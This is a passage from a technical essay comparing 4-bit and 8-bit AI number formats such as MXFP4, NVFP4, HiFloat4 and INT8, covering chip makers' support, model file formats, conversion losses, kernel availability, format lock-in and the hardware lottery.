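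Meta tried to recover that gain in software. One of its two methods lets the largest number in a block overflow slightly. If that number is 3.3 after scaling, it rounds to 3. Halving the scale makes it 6.6, which is cut to 6, the format's maximum. The relative error is about 9% either way, but the smaller numbers in the block are now rounded in finer steps. The other method gives every 128 values an additional, more precise scale. Together, the two methods reduced the accuracy gap to less than 1% on average, but matrix multiplication took 6.2% longer.

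Meta calls its version of MXFP4 a software-only improvement, but it uses blocks of 16 values, and Nvidia's MXFP4 circuits accept only blocks of 32. Meta therefore ran it on Nvidia's NVFP4 circuits and restricted the scales to powers of two. A chip whose circuits accept only standard MXFP4 could not use the smaller blocks in the same way, because its designers fixed the block size, though software could still change how it chooses each block's scale.

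Frumkin and colleagues, at the chip maker AMD, compared the formats on six models with between 1 and 8 billion weights. They varied the rotation, the rule for choosing scales and the method for correcting rounding errors. The choice of method affected accuracy as much as the choice of format, and neither 4-bit format was more accurate on every model when each was used with a suitable method. Rotation helped MXFP4 considerably but was often useless or harmful for NVFP4. Adding a tensor scale to MXFP4 did not improve its average accuracy.

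Meta and AMD have a stake in MXFP4. Meta is one of the companies behind the MX specification, and three of the five AMD researchers co-wrote the 2023 paper that presented the MX formats. Gupta and colleagues, mostly at universities and the cloud company Together AI, designed neither format. Their search for better scales raised one model's NVFP4 score on a mathematics test by up to 15 points. Better methods can therefore widen the gap between the formats as well as narrow it, and a comparison that improves only one of them is weak evidence of which is better.

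### How much faster 4-bit arithmetic makes a model

On Nvidia's GB300 chips, 4-bit multiplication is three times as fast as 8-bit and six times as fast as BF16. These are peak speeds, and they are the same for MXFP4 and NVFP4. Whole training runs speed up by much less:

| Source | Compared with | Gain in training speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | FP8 | 31–73% |
| Thinking Machines Lab's *End-to-End 4-Bit Training* | MXFP8 | 8% in the main phase, 20% in reinforcement learning |
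| *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) | BF16 | about 20% |

The gains are smaller because only part of the work uses 4-bit numbers. Nvidia kept the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, in higher precision. Thinking Machines Lab, which uses NVFP4 but did not design it, applied it only to some layers and only when computing the model's predictions. To calculate corrections from the model's errors, the company used MXFP8, because rounding errors that consistently go in one direction can build up over many steps. Tripling the speed of about a ninth of the work and leaving the rest unchanged would give an 8% gain.

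Inference should benefit more than training, since it skips the learning step and often spends much of its time loading weights from memory. NVFP4 weights take up 3.6 times less space than BF16 weights, whether or not the chip has 4-bit circuits. The efficiency gap for a 4-bit format is therefore at most a factor of about three over 8-bit arithmetic on these chips, compared with a factor of 500 for encoding video.

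### Huawei's HiFloat4

HiFloat4 is a 4-bit format from Huawei's chip designers. Its blocks hold 64 values, four times as many as NVFP4's, and each block has 32 bits of scaling information. Eight of those bits encode a scale for the whole block. Each of the next eight bits either doubles a group of eight values or leaves it unchanged, and each of the last sixteen does the same for a group of four. This comes to 4 + 32 ÷ 64 = 4.5 bits per value, the same as NVFP4.

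The doubling bits partly serve as an exponent, so the values themselves can be evenly spaced, in steps of 0.25 from −1.75 to 1.75. A value doubled twice can reach 7. Within one block, the largest possible value is 28 times the smallest positive value, compared with 12 times in MXFP4 and NVFP4. Microsoft and Meta had tried a similar idea in an earlier format, MX4. It used blocks of 16 values, and the extra scaling bits left room for only three bits per value, which made it less accurate than a plain 4-bit block format.

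Luo and colleagues compared HiFloat4 with NVFP4 and MXFP4 on random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution. The squared error was 1.32 times HiFloat4's with NVFP4 and 1.89 times with MXFP4. Relative to BF16, the average scores of four small language models fell by 1.1 percentage points with HiFloat4 and 1.6 with NVFP4. The difference was much larger for LongCat, a model with 560 billion weights. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.2% to 39.0% with NVFP4 but only to 58.0% with HiFloat4.

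Huawei designed HiFloat4 and ran all these tests, using chips that imitated 4-bit rounding in higher precision. Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. On DeepSeek-V3.1, HiFloat4 scored one point higher than the BF16 original. Rounding can only remove information, so that gain is probably chance, and a half-point lead over NVFP4 could be too. LongCat's 19-point difference is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from one test on one model.

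Huawei also estimates that adding HiFloat4 to an existing matrix unit would take about a third of the extra area that NVFP4 needs and use about 10% less power. HiFloat4 needs one multiplication by the main scales for every 64 values, while NVFP4 needs four.

### Integers against floating point

Floating point became the usual choice for small AI formats because it handles outliers better than integers do. Block scaling already limits the damage from outliers, so integers might now be good enough. *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, tested this.

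They found that the answer depends on a block's crest factor, κ, which is its largest number divided by its typical size (the root mean square). An integer format has even steps, and the largest number determines how wide they are. A high crest factor therefore means coarse steps for most of the block. For 8-bit formats with MX scales, the accuracy in decibels is approximately

INT8: 4.78 + 6.02 × 8 − 3.5 − 20 × log₁₀(κ)

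FP8 (E4M3): 13.80 + 6.02 × 3

The 8 is the number of bits in INT8, the 3 is the number of mantissa bits in E4M3, and the 3.5 is the loss from rounding the scale to a power of two. FP8 comes to about 31.9 decibels regardless of the crest factor, κ, as long as the numbers stay within the format's range. INT8 is more accurate than FP8 when κ is below 7.55.

Chen and colleagues then measured crest factors in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model. When each block of 32 numbers shared one scale, three quarters of the tensors had an average crest factor of 2.96 or less. At 2.96, INT8 reaches 40 decibels, 8 more than FP8, so its squared error is less than a sixth as large. When a whole row of numbers shared one scale, that figure rose to 11.97, and FP8 was better. At 4 bits, integers are better only when the crest factor is below about 2.04 with MXFP4's kind of scaling, or 2.39 with NVFP4's, so floating point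 is either ahead or much closer to integers than at 8 bits.

The team also quantized 12 language models and compared their predictions with those of the BF16 originals. This table counts the models on which each kind of format stayed closer to the original:

| Bits and scaling | Integer closer | Floating point closer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, MX | 12 | 0 |
| 6 bits, MX | 0 | 12 |
| 4 bits, MX | 0 | 12 |
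| 4 bits, NVFP4's scaling | 0 | 12 |
| 4 bits, NVFP4's scaling, after rotation | 12 | 0 |

The last row makes 4-bit integers look better than they are, because rotation made NVFP4 worse on most of these models and a user would normally leave it out. If each format gets the treatment that suits it better, each wins on six models in the study's detailed results. Chen and colleagues also devised the 4-bit integer format that uses NVFP4's scaling, so this result, too, comes from a format's own designers.

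The 8-bit result is more consistent, but its practical effect on accuracy is small. A model with a billion weights averaged 57.0% across tests when trained in INT8, and 56.9% when trained in either FP8 or BF16.

Energy could be a better reason to choose integers. Chen and colleagues estimated that a matrix unit for 8-bit integers would use 37% less energy and 21% less area than one for MXFP8. At 4 bits, with NVFP4's scaling, integers would use 38% less energy. The saving comes from addition, because a chip can add integers directly but has to shift one of two floating-point numbers to align them when their exponents differ.

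These figures come from counting logic gates, not from measuring a chip. The count leaves out wiring, memory and the circuits that convert numbers into the format. If the matrix unit used half of a chip's energy, reducing the unit's energy use by 37% would reduce the chip's total by about 18%.

### Whether any format is clearly best

Lock-in would be harmful in Liebowitz and Margolis's third degree only if the industry passed over a better format. The strongest candidate is 8-bit integers with block scaling. In theory, this format should have an advantage over MXFP8, and it did in all 12 models. But both formats are accurate enough for most purposes, so the case for switching to integers depends on the energy saving, which a chip maker would want to see in a working chip before redesigning its circuits.

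No 4-bit format is clearly best. NVFP4 is more accurate than MXFP4 under the standard rules, for well-understood reasons, but it needs more memory and a larger matrix unit, and software can close much of the accuracy gap. HiFloat4 may be better than both, though so far the evidence comes only from Huawei. If the industry settled on NVFP4 or MXFP4 today and later regretted it, that would be a second-degree case, because the industry could not have learned from today's tests which format to choose.

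## What holds an AI number format in place

No 4-bit format is clearly the most accurate, so a company's choice may depend more on the chips it can get, the files that model makers publish and the software that already exists. Any of these could keep a format in use after a better one appears. Whether chip makers drop older formats gives a first indication of how strong this effect is, because they would find it hard to drop a format that many customers depend on.

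### What chip makers have added and dropped

This table shows the main changes in the formats that each generation of chips can multiply directly:

| Chip | Year | Change in native support |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Volta | 2017 | Starts with FP16 |
| Nvidia Turing | 2018 | Adds INT8 and INT4 |
| Nvidia Ampere (A100) | 2020 | Adds BF16 |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | 2022 | Adds FP8, drops INT4 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200) | 2024 | Adds 6-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4 |
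| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (B300) | 2025 | Speeds up NVFP4, cuts INT8 to about 1/30 of its former speed |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | Speeds up NVFP4 again, leaves INT8 very slow |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | Adds FP8 |
| AMD MI350X and MI355X | 2025 | Adds MXFP6 and MXFP4 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | Adds a floating-point scale format |
| Google TPU v1 | 2015 | Starts with INT8 |
| Google TPU v2 | 2017 | Replaces INT8 with BF16 |
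| Google TPU v4 | 2021 | Brings INT8 back beside BF16 |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | Adds FP8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | Starts with FP16 and INT8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | Adds FP8, MXFP8, MXFP4 and Huawei's own HiFloat8 |

INT4 arithmetic lasted two generations in Nvidia's data-centre chips. *Compute Capabilities*, part of Nvidia's programming manual, lists INT4 for Turing and Ampere but not for Hopper or Blackwell. Nvidia's H100 datasheet doesn't list INT4 either, though it lists seven JPEG decoders.

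Nvidia cut back INT8 too, though far more people used it. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (Chen, 2026) compares the company's published peak speeds, which are rounded marketing figures. The H200 and B200 each run INT8 at the same speed as FP8. The B300 runs FP8 at the B200's speed of 4.5 quadrillion operations a second, but INT8 at only 0.15 quadrillion. Chen knew of no independent measurement of INT8 on the B300.

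In return, the B300 got matrix units that run NVFP4 up to 50% faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025). Rubin, the next generation, continues in the same direction. Wccftech gives its peak as 17.5 quadrillion operations a second in FP8, 70 times its 0.25 quadrillion in INT8. Nvidia still lists INT8 as a format Rubin supports, so a buyer has to check a format's speed as well as whether it is listed.

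Scientific users had a similar loss with the B300, whose matrix units run FP64, the 64-bit format of IEEE 754, at 1.2 trillion operations a second, down from 37 trillion on the B200. IBM, by contrast, never dropped base 16 from its mainframes.

Nvidia warns that it may make more such changes. Since Hopper, its manual has classed some features, including some matrix operations, as architecture-specific, meaning that later chips may lack them or change them significantly. A program compiled to use those features runs only on the generation it was compiled for.

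Nvidia gave up INT8 speed for a 4-bit format that runs three times as fast as FP8 on the same chip. That could be a sensible trade even if INT8 is the better 8-bit format. So the cut to INT8 may not show that the market failed to pick the best format, even though 8-bit integers with block scaling did better than MXFP8 in the tests from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance.

### The formats of published models

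A company that publishes an open model releases its weights as a file, often already quantized. If most files came in one chip maker's format, owners of other chips would be at a disadvantage. So far they have come in several:

| Model | Format of the published weights |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025) | Mostly MXFP4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | FP8 with power-of-two scales |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | Mostly INT4 |
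| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | MXFP4 and FP8 |
| Tencent's Hy3 (2026) | Separate BF16 and FP8 versions |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | NVFP4, FP8 and BF16 in one file |

Kimi came out in INT4 three years after Nvidia removed INT4 arithmetic from its data-centre chips. This was possible because software can store weights in INT4 and expand them to BF16 just before multiplying, so a file's format need not match the format the chip calculates in. The published version of gpt-oss uses MXFP4 the same way. Luo and colleagues complain that such models leave the chips' 4-bit arithmetic unused.

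DeepSeek's choice of the UE8M0 scale format attracted attention because the company said it had picked the format for the next generation of Chinese chips. A UE8M0 scale is an unsigned number with eight exponent bits and no mantissa, so it is always a power of two. The MX formats use the same kind of scale. DeepSeek shares each scale among more values than MXFP8 does, but software can copy one scale to several smaller blocks without changing any weight. The format therefore suits Nvidia's and AMD's chips as well as Chinese chips that support MXFP8.

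Chip makers also publish converted versions of other companies' models. Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* lists ready-made NVFP4 versions of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta. AMD publishes MXFP4 versions of many of the same models. It has also converted DeepSeek V4 Pro from MXFP4 to NVFP4, according to an AMD model card, although its MI355X chip has no NVFP4 circuits.

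### Expanding a model and rounding it again

Whether a conversion loses anything depends on how many significant binary digits the new format can store. An E2M1 value has at most two, and an E4M3 scale has at most four, so their product has at most six. BF16 stores eight, so it can represent every NVFP4 weight exactly, provided the software applies the tensor scale separately. Expanding MXFP4 to MXFP8 is even simpler, because every E2M1 value is also an E4M3 value and the software just copies the scale.

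Converting one 4-bit format to another usually means rounding again. INT4 can store 5 and 7, for instance, but E2M1 goes from 4 to 6 and stops there. NVFP4 and MXFP4 both use E2M1, but their scales differ. Take the block from the comparison of those formats, which started as 7.0, 2.6, −1.2 and 0.4:

| Original | NVFP4 | NVFP4, then MXFP4 | MXFP4 directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 6.75 | 6 | 6 |
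| 2.6 | 2.25 | 2 | 3 |
| −1.2 | −1.125 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of squared errors | about 0.22 | 1.41 | 1.21 |

Rounding 2.6 in two steps gives 2, while rounding it once gives 3. Converting NVFP4 to MXFP4 also makes two blocks share one scale, because MXFP4's blocks are twice as long. If the neighbouring block contains nothing larger than 0.24, all of its values become zero.

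These losses may not matter much in practice. *Efficiently Serving NVFP4 Models on AMD Instinct™ MI350X/MI355X Accelerators* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes AMD software that converts an NVFP4 model to MXFP4 as it loads. The software expands one layer, rounds it to MXFP4, and discards the expanded copy before starting the next, so the whole expanded model never has to fit in memory. While the model runs, the software also rounds activations to MXFP4 so the chip can multiply with its 4-bit circuits.

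Five large models ran at within about 1% of the speed of versions that AMD had converted to MXFP4 in advance. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the converted models' scores were between 98.7% and 100.7% of the originals'. AMD also compared the conversion with software that imitated NVFP4 exactly, and neither was consistently better on harder tests in science and competition mathematics.

Those harder tests could miss a moderate loss, since changing the random seed alone moved scores by 5 to 10%. With randomness turned off, the conversion changed the wording of every answer, though about nine in ten questions kept the same outcome, right or wrong.

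AMD found that the second rounding more than doubled the squared error. The two sets of errors were almost independent, so they partly cancelled. AMD's own figures don't support its claim that most of the remaining error averages out when the chip adds up thousands of products. AMD puts the error in individual weights at around 14%, and the signal-to-noise ratio of 17 decibels in the output also means an error of about 14%. The test scores are better evidence that the models tolerate the conversion.

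An earlier AMD model lost accuracy on a harder test. According to AMD's *DeepSeek-R1-MXFP4*, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 78.0 to 69.57 after conversion, while its GSM8K score fell by less than two points. The competition had only 30 problems, so the drop represents two or three problems.

A model's owner can avoid rounding twice by going back to the BF16 original. That doesn't help if the owner trained the model to work in 4 bits, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking, because the training has adapted the weights to a particular set of rounded values. This training therefore ties a model to its format more closely than quantizing it afterwards does.

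### Running a 4-bit model on an older chip

Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion weights. According to Nvidia, quantization reduced its file from 1,121 gigabytes to 352.3, or about 5 bits per weight. Most layers of this kind of model contain many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The experts hold most of the weights, and Nvidia stored nearly all of them in NVFP4. It kept the attention layers in BF16 and used FP8 for several other parts.

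The same NVFP4 file runs on Blackwell and Hopper. Blackwell multiplies NVFP4 weights by NVFP4 activations directly. Hopper has no 4-bit circuits, so the software expands the weights to BF16 as it needs them, which still saves memory but doesn't provide the faster arithmetic.

How much that loss matters depends on how many tokens the chip processes at once. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second from memory. It can do about 990 trillion BF16 operations a second, or twice as many in FP8. Each weight takes part in a multiplication and an addition for every token that uses it. Assume that the chip reads and calculates at the same time, so that the slower of the two sets the pace, and ignore the scales and the work of expanding the weights. Compared with a BF16 model, the speeds would be:

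| Tokens at once | 4-bit weights, BF16 arithmetic | 8-bit weights, FP8 arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 3 times | 2 times |
| 200 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 1,000 | no gain | 2 times |

When a chip processes few tokens at once, it spends most of its time waiting for weights, so smaller weights speed it up with almost no drawback. The H100 gets the full benefit up to about 75 tokens. Red Hat (2024) gives a limit of 25 to 50 for chips that do fewer operations per byte read. With 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and storing the weights in 4 bits does not make BF16 arithmetic faster.

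Dividing a model's layers into experts lets the older chip do well even when the software processes more tokens at once. According to vLLM (2026), Hy3 has 192 experts in a layer and uses eight for each token. If the software processes 1,000 tokens at once and they are spread evenly across the experts, each expert handles only about 42. Long prompts are harder for an older chip because the model reads thousands of tokens together.

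Nvidia considered running Nemotron on Hopper with 8-bit weights and arithmetic, which would have used the chip's FP8 circuits. The larger weights left too little memory for multi-token prediction, a technique that drafts several tokens at a time. The version with 4-bit weights and BF16 arithmetic matched or beat the 8-bit version when it used multi-token prediction.

AMD had less success with a similar fallback on the MI355X. Its software expands NVFP4 weights to BF16, but AMD recommends this for checking accuracy, not for serving customers. For models without experts, the software writes the expanded weights to the chip's main memory and then reads them back, which moves about 4.5 bytes per weight. An ordinary BF16 model moves 2 bytes, and expanding the weights inside the chip would move only half a byte. For models with experts, the software expands the weights inside the chip, which still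 adds work. How much a fallback helps therefore depends heavily on who wrote the software and how carefully.

### Kernels and tuning

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular kind of chip. Writing fast kernels takes specialised work, and each combination of weight format, activation format, scaling method and chip may need its own kernel. A format without good kernels can be slow or unusable even on a chip that has circuits for it.

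INT8 is the clearest example. In August 2026, Chen traced the format through Nvidia's documentation, its CUTLASS kernel library, and vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models. Nvidia's Blackwell generation introduced a new family of matrix instructions, but Nvidia made the INT8 version available on the B200 and not on the B300. CUTLASS therefore leaves out the new INT8 kernels when a developer builds it for the B300, which can run INT8 only through an older kind of instruction.

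vLLM had no pre-built INT8 kernel for any Blackwell chip, and that included the B200. The B200 runs INT8 at full speed, and CUTLASS supports it there, so the hardware cannot explain the omission. vLLM's developers had simply not included the kernel. SGLang's settings files show a similar neglect of INT8. They contain tuned INT8 settings for the A100, A800 and H20, and FP8 settings for many more chips, among them the B200 and AMD's MI300X.

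An INT8 model on a B300 passes all of vLLM's checks and loads, but fails at its first calculation. Users can avoid this by changing one setting, which makes vLLM use a kernel written in Triton, a language whose compiler generates code for whatever chip is present. Chen confirmed on an older Nvidia chip that the setting works and gives identical output, but did not measure its speed on a B300.

He argues that a format is available only if every layer of hardware and software supports it. The evidence supports this for INT8, although it covers only a few programs on one date. A developer could add the missing B200 kernel in an afternoon, but no software update can restore the B300's lost speed.

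Even Nvidia's preferred format can lack good kernels. In *State of native NVFP4 kernel support on GB10*, a discussion on Nvidia's forum about its small desktop chip, one user wrote that kernels for 4-bit weights and activations hardly existed. Another replied that they existed but were not yet faster than Marlin, an established kernel that uses INT4 weights and calculates in 16 bits. These are users' impressions, but they are consistent with the performance expected of a desktop machine, which typically processes few tokens at once.

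A newer library called Humming reduces the number of kernels that people have to write by hand. vLLM's *Announcing Humming* (2026) explains how it works:

1. Humming converts a model file into a common description, which records the weight format, the scale format and the block size as separate settings.
2. It rearranges the weights into the layout that suits the user's chip.
3. It chooses how to divide up the work, based on the chip and the number of tokens.
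4. It assembles a kernel from shared parts and compiles it, then keeps the result for later use.

A new format then needs a new part instead of a complete set of kernels. Humming covers most weight formats of up to 8 bits, including INT4, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Its developers, Ant Group and vLLM, list Nvidia chips from Turing to Rubin among the supported hardware. They also report that Humming outperforms several existing libraries on many workloads, but no outside group appears to have confirmed this yet.

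Humming runs only on Nvidia's chips and others compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, such as the Zhenwu 810E from Alibaba's chip company T-Head. Humming makes it easier to change format but not to stop using CUDA.

AMD has put part of the same solution into hardware. According to AMD, the MI455X has an instruction that looks up 4-bit values in a table and converts them to 4-, 6- or 8-bit floating point just before multiplication. A 4-bit code has sixteen possible values, so a table of sixteen entries can translate any 4-bit format. For example, INT4 includes the values 5 and 7, which E2M1 lacks but FP8 can represent exactly. A chip with this instruction could support a 4-bit format that its designers did not plan for, though it would calculate at 8-bit speed if the values needed FP8.

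### One large supplier

Nvidia sells most of the chips that data centres use for AI, so its decisions affect far more users than any other chip maker's do. It designed NVFP4, built the circuits for it, wrote conversion tools and published converted models. In Katz and Shapiro's terms, NVFP4 has a sponsor that can pay for early adoption. MXFP4 has several companies behind it, but each gets only part of the benefit of promoting it.

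A format's sponsor can also abandon it. Nvidia cut INT8 speed on the B300 even though many companies had INT8 models. Customers could keep older chips for a while or convert the original weights to FP8. A large supplier gives a format a strong start, but the format lasts only as long as the supplier is willing to use chip area for it.

Software is a larger obstacle for customers who want to leave Nvidia. According to XPU.pub (2026), AMD's MI455X lowers this barrier because its design and performance are now close to those of Nvidia's chips. In a white paper, AMD promises customers freedom from "proprietary software lock-in". This is a sales claim, but it shows that AMD thinks customers feel tied to their software.

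The speed at stake is smaller than it is for video. Tom's Hardware lists the MI455X at about 40 quadrillion operations a second in MXFP4 and 20 quadrillion in MXFP8. A company that had to use 8-bit arithmetic on this chip would lose at most a factor of two in speed, or about three on Nvidia's chips. That is a serious loss for a company that spends billions on chips, but a rival format can still compete if it has another advantage, such as better accuracy.

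### Standards that leave room for rivals

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group for data-centre hardware, published the MX specification in September 2023. AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm wrote it together. It defines how to encode blocks and scales but allows different methods of producing them. For example, AMD has described rounding methods that improve accuracy but that the OCP's paper does not spell out. Two companies can therefore follow the specification and still get different results from the same model.

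Nvidia and Huawei treat the shared MX standard as a minimum and add formats of their own. Nvidia supports MXFP4 but promotes NVFP4. Huawei's chips support MX formats alongside its HiFloat8, and it has said that the Ascend 960, planned for late 2027, will add HiFloat4.

Competition is also changing what AMD builds. The MI455X adds a floating-point format for scales, which the MX specification limits to powers of two. According to ServeTheHome, AMD expects changes to the chip's matrix units to reduce rounding errors in 4-bit training. Floating-point scales are the main reason for NVFP4's higher accuracy, so AMD seems to be moving towards Nvidia's design. However, Tom's Hardware lists no NVFP4 speed for the MI455X.

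An IEEE working group, P3109, is writing a more general standard for machine-learning arithmetic. By 2025 it had published interim reports but no final standard. The group defines families of small formats by a few parameters and sets exact rules for rounding and special values. Its 8-bit formats have a single zero, for example, while the OCP's FP8 has a positive and a negative zero. A chip built for the OCP's version would need some changes to comply with P3109.

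P3109 is writing its standard after several companies have sold large numbers of AI chips with their own formats, whereas the IEEE 754 committee began before most microcomputers had floating-point circuits. P3109 may influence rounding rules and names more than chip makers' choice of 4-bit format. But chip makers redesign their matrix units often, so a useful standard could still reach new chips within a few years.

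### Why data centres can switch faster than video viewers

A company that runs AI models in a data centre usually chooses the chips, software and number format itself or rents all three from a cloud company. Its users see only the model's answers, so they don't need to do anything when the format changes. A streaming service, by contrast, depends on its viewers' televisions, which it cannot replace.

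Conversion also takes much less time for a model than for a video library. AMD's software added between 12 and 55 seconds to the start-up time of the five models tested. If conversion took 34 seconds, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, and doubled the model's speed, the server would make up the lost time after 34 seconds of operation. Once the weights are converted, the server uses them for every request.

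Several formats can coexist for the same reason. AMD's *Serve Kimi-K2.5-MXFP4 on MI355X with ATOM* reports that, for a single model, Kimi-K2.5, the company tried INT4, INT8 and FP8 on the MI300X and MI325X, and used MXFP4 on the MI355X. A company with all of these chips could keep one original copy of the model and convert it for each chip. It would still have to test every version, and engineers who maintain four sets of kernels have less time to improve any of them.

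New data-centre chips can also take over the work before the old ones wear out, because each new chip does more. The MI455X has four times the peak MXFP4 speed of the MI355X, so a company with 1,000 MI355X chips would need to add only 250 MI455X chips for the new chips to provide half of its MXFP4 capacity. With phones, 250 new devices among 1,250 would give a new format only 20% of users.

Old chips still matter to companies that cannot afford or obtain new ones. Tencent tuned Hy3's kernels for Nvidia's Hopper generation and got especially good results on the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export rules. Hy3 has BF16 and FP8 versions, and Hopper supports both formats. Export restrictions may therefore keep older formats in use in China for longer, unless companies there switch to domestic chips with 4-bit arithmetic.

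### Phones and embedded devices

An app developer can't choose or replace the chip in a user's phone, so the app has to run on AI circuits from several makers and several years. Many of these circuits support INT8, which makes it an attractive choice. The developer could instead supply a version for each chip or convert the model when the user installs the app. Game studios had the same problem with textures until Basis Universal let them distribute a single file.

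Language models on phones depend relatively little on native support for a number format. A phone generating text for one person processes about one token at a time, so it spends most of its time reading the weights from memory. INT4 weights therefore bring most of their benefit even if the chip expands them before calculating.

In image recognition, by contrast, the speed of the arithmetic matters far more than the size of the weights, because a typical vision model applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. At 100 × 100 positions, the chip uses each weight 10,000 times per image. Some chips for small devices also offer very little choice of format. Google's Edge TPU, on sale since 2019, runs only models quantized to 8-bit integers. Anything else has to run on the device's general processor.

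Such devices can outlast several changes of format in data centres. If owners replace 8% of cars a year, only about half of all cars will have a new chip eight years after it becomes standard in new cars. A manufacturer may also have to repeat its safety tests when an AI model's numbers change, even if average accuracy stays the same.

Chip makers can commit to the wrong format in AI, too. AMD's Versal AI Edge chips for embedded devices support two formats called MX6 and MX9, according to Luo and colleagues. Despite the names, neither is part of the OCP's MX specification, which uses a different block structure. A data-centre operator could convert its models and buy different chips next time, but a manufacturer that has built the chip into a car or a factory robot may have to support the chip's formats for a decade or more.

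## Chips built for one model architecture or one model

A data centre can convert a model from one number format to another in under a minute, but changing the kinds of calculation a chip does well takes a new chip. Designers can fix more or less of a model in the circuit:

| Design | What the circuit fixes | What software can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix unit | Multiplication of dense blocks of numbers | The whole model, if most of its work is such multiplication |
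| 2:4 sparsity | A pattern of zeros among the weights | Which weights are zero, and whether to use the feature |
| Transformer-only chip | The main operations of one family of models | The model's weights, size and smaller details |
| Fixed-model chip | The weights themselves | Small additions to the model |

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) defines a hardware lottery as a research idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. An idea can also lose because it lacks suitable hardware. For example, Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but had trouble making its parts precisely enough, and others rediscovered his ideas a century later.

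Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the usual way of training them, by 1963, and reinvented it twice. Hooker blames much of the delay that followed on processors that handled one instruction at a time and waited for data from memory. Some companies built special AI computers in the 1980s, but mostly for programs based on logic. In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics chips, made for games, were good at multiplying matrices. In 2012, one team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

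Hooker argues that specialised chips make it more expensive to pursue unusual designs. Capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips and Google's TPUs. Developing a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years, so building one for capsule networks was hardly practical. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, adds that the hardware lottery, in which ideas succeed because they suit existing hardware, can also speed up research by concentrating effort on those ideas.

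Hooker admits that nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Slowness on a graphics chip is weak evidence that the hardware held an idea back, because bad ideas can be slow too. Stronger evidence would be that the idea did better than its rivals with the same number of operations, or that it succeeded once suitable chips arrived. Neural networks did succeed once suitable chips arrived, although large collections of training images and better training methods arrived in the same period. For capsule networks, the only evidence is that they are slow.

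Counting operations matters because chips run some much faster than others. An H100 can do about 990 trillion BF16 operations a second in its matrix units, but only 67 trillion 32-bit operations outside them. Suppose a new method needs a fifth of the operations of the usual one, but none of them can run in the matrix units. The new method would take about three times as long, and a researcher who compared only running times would reject it.

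### Two zeros in every four weights

Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and developers can often prune (remove) them with little effect on the output. Pruning doesn't speed up a matrix unit, because multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Hooker listed unrestricted pruning among the successful methods that chips of the time could not exploit, and expected later chips to correct this.

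In 2020, Nvidia's A100 chip introduced a compromise called 2:4 structured sparsity, which requires at least two zeros in every group of four neighbouring weights. The chip stores only the other two weights, with a 2-bit position for each, so four 16-bit weights take up 36 bits instead of 64. It then picks out the matching activations and does half as many multiplications, which doubles its peak speed.

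The fixed pattern does more damage than free pruning because it removes two weights from every group of four, even when all four are large. Removing the two smallest weights from a group of 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.05 hardly matters, but in a group of 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.6, the developer has to remove −0.7 and 0.6. The model usually needs further training to recover.

It is hard to establish how much customers use these structured sparsity circuits. When the start-up Etched compared its planned chip with Nvidia's in 2024, it quoted Nvidia's speeds without sparsity. That is weak evidence of low use, since Etched had a reason to choose the lower figure. A better reason to doubt that the circuits are widely used is that large open models now save work in other ways. Quantization shrinks the weights without removing any. Mixture-of-experts models skip most of their weights, but they skip whole matrices,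 so an ordinary matrix unit can process the rest at full speed. Structured sparsity may therefore resemble Jazelle, a circuit for running Java that few programs used even though millions of phones had it.

### Attention and its rivals

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Their attention layers compare each token with every earlier one, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for a 1,000-token text and 5 billion for a 100,000-token text. The model also keeps data about every earlier token in memory. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the data for 100,000 tokens takes up about 13 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, nearly as much as the weights.

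A state-space model, such as Mamba, keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updates it with each token. Processing long texts this way takes much less computation, but the summary can lose details that matter later. Hybrid models therefore combine state-space or similar layers with some attention layers.

Existing chips influenced the design of Mamba, the transformer's rival, but did not exclude it. The first version, from 2023, made little use of matrix units. In 2024 its designers, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, restricted how the summary could change, which turned most of the calculation into matrix multiplication and made it much faster on graphics chips.

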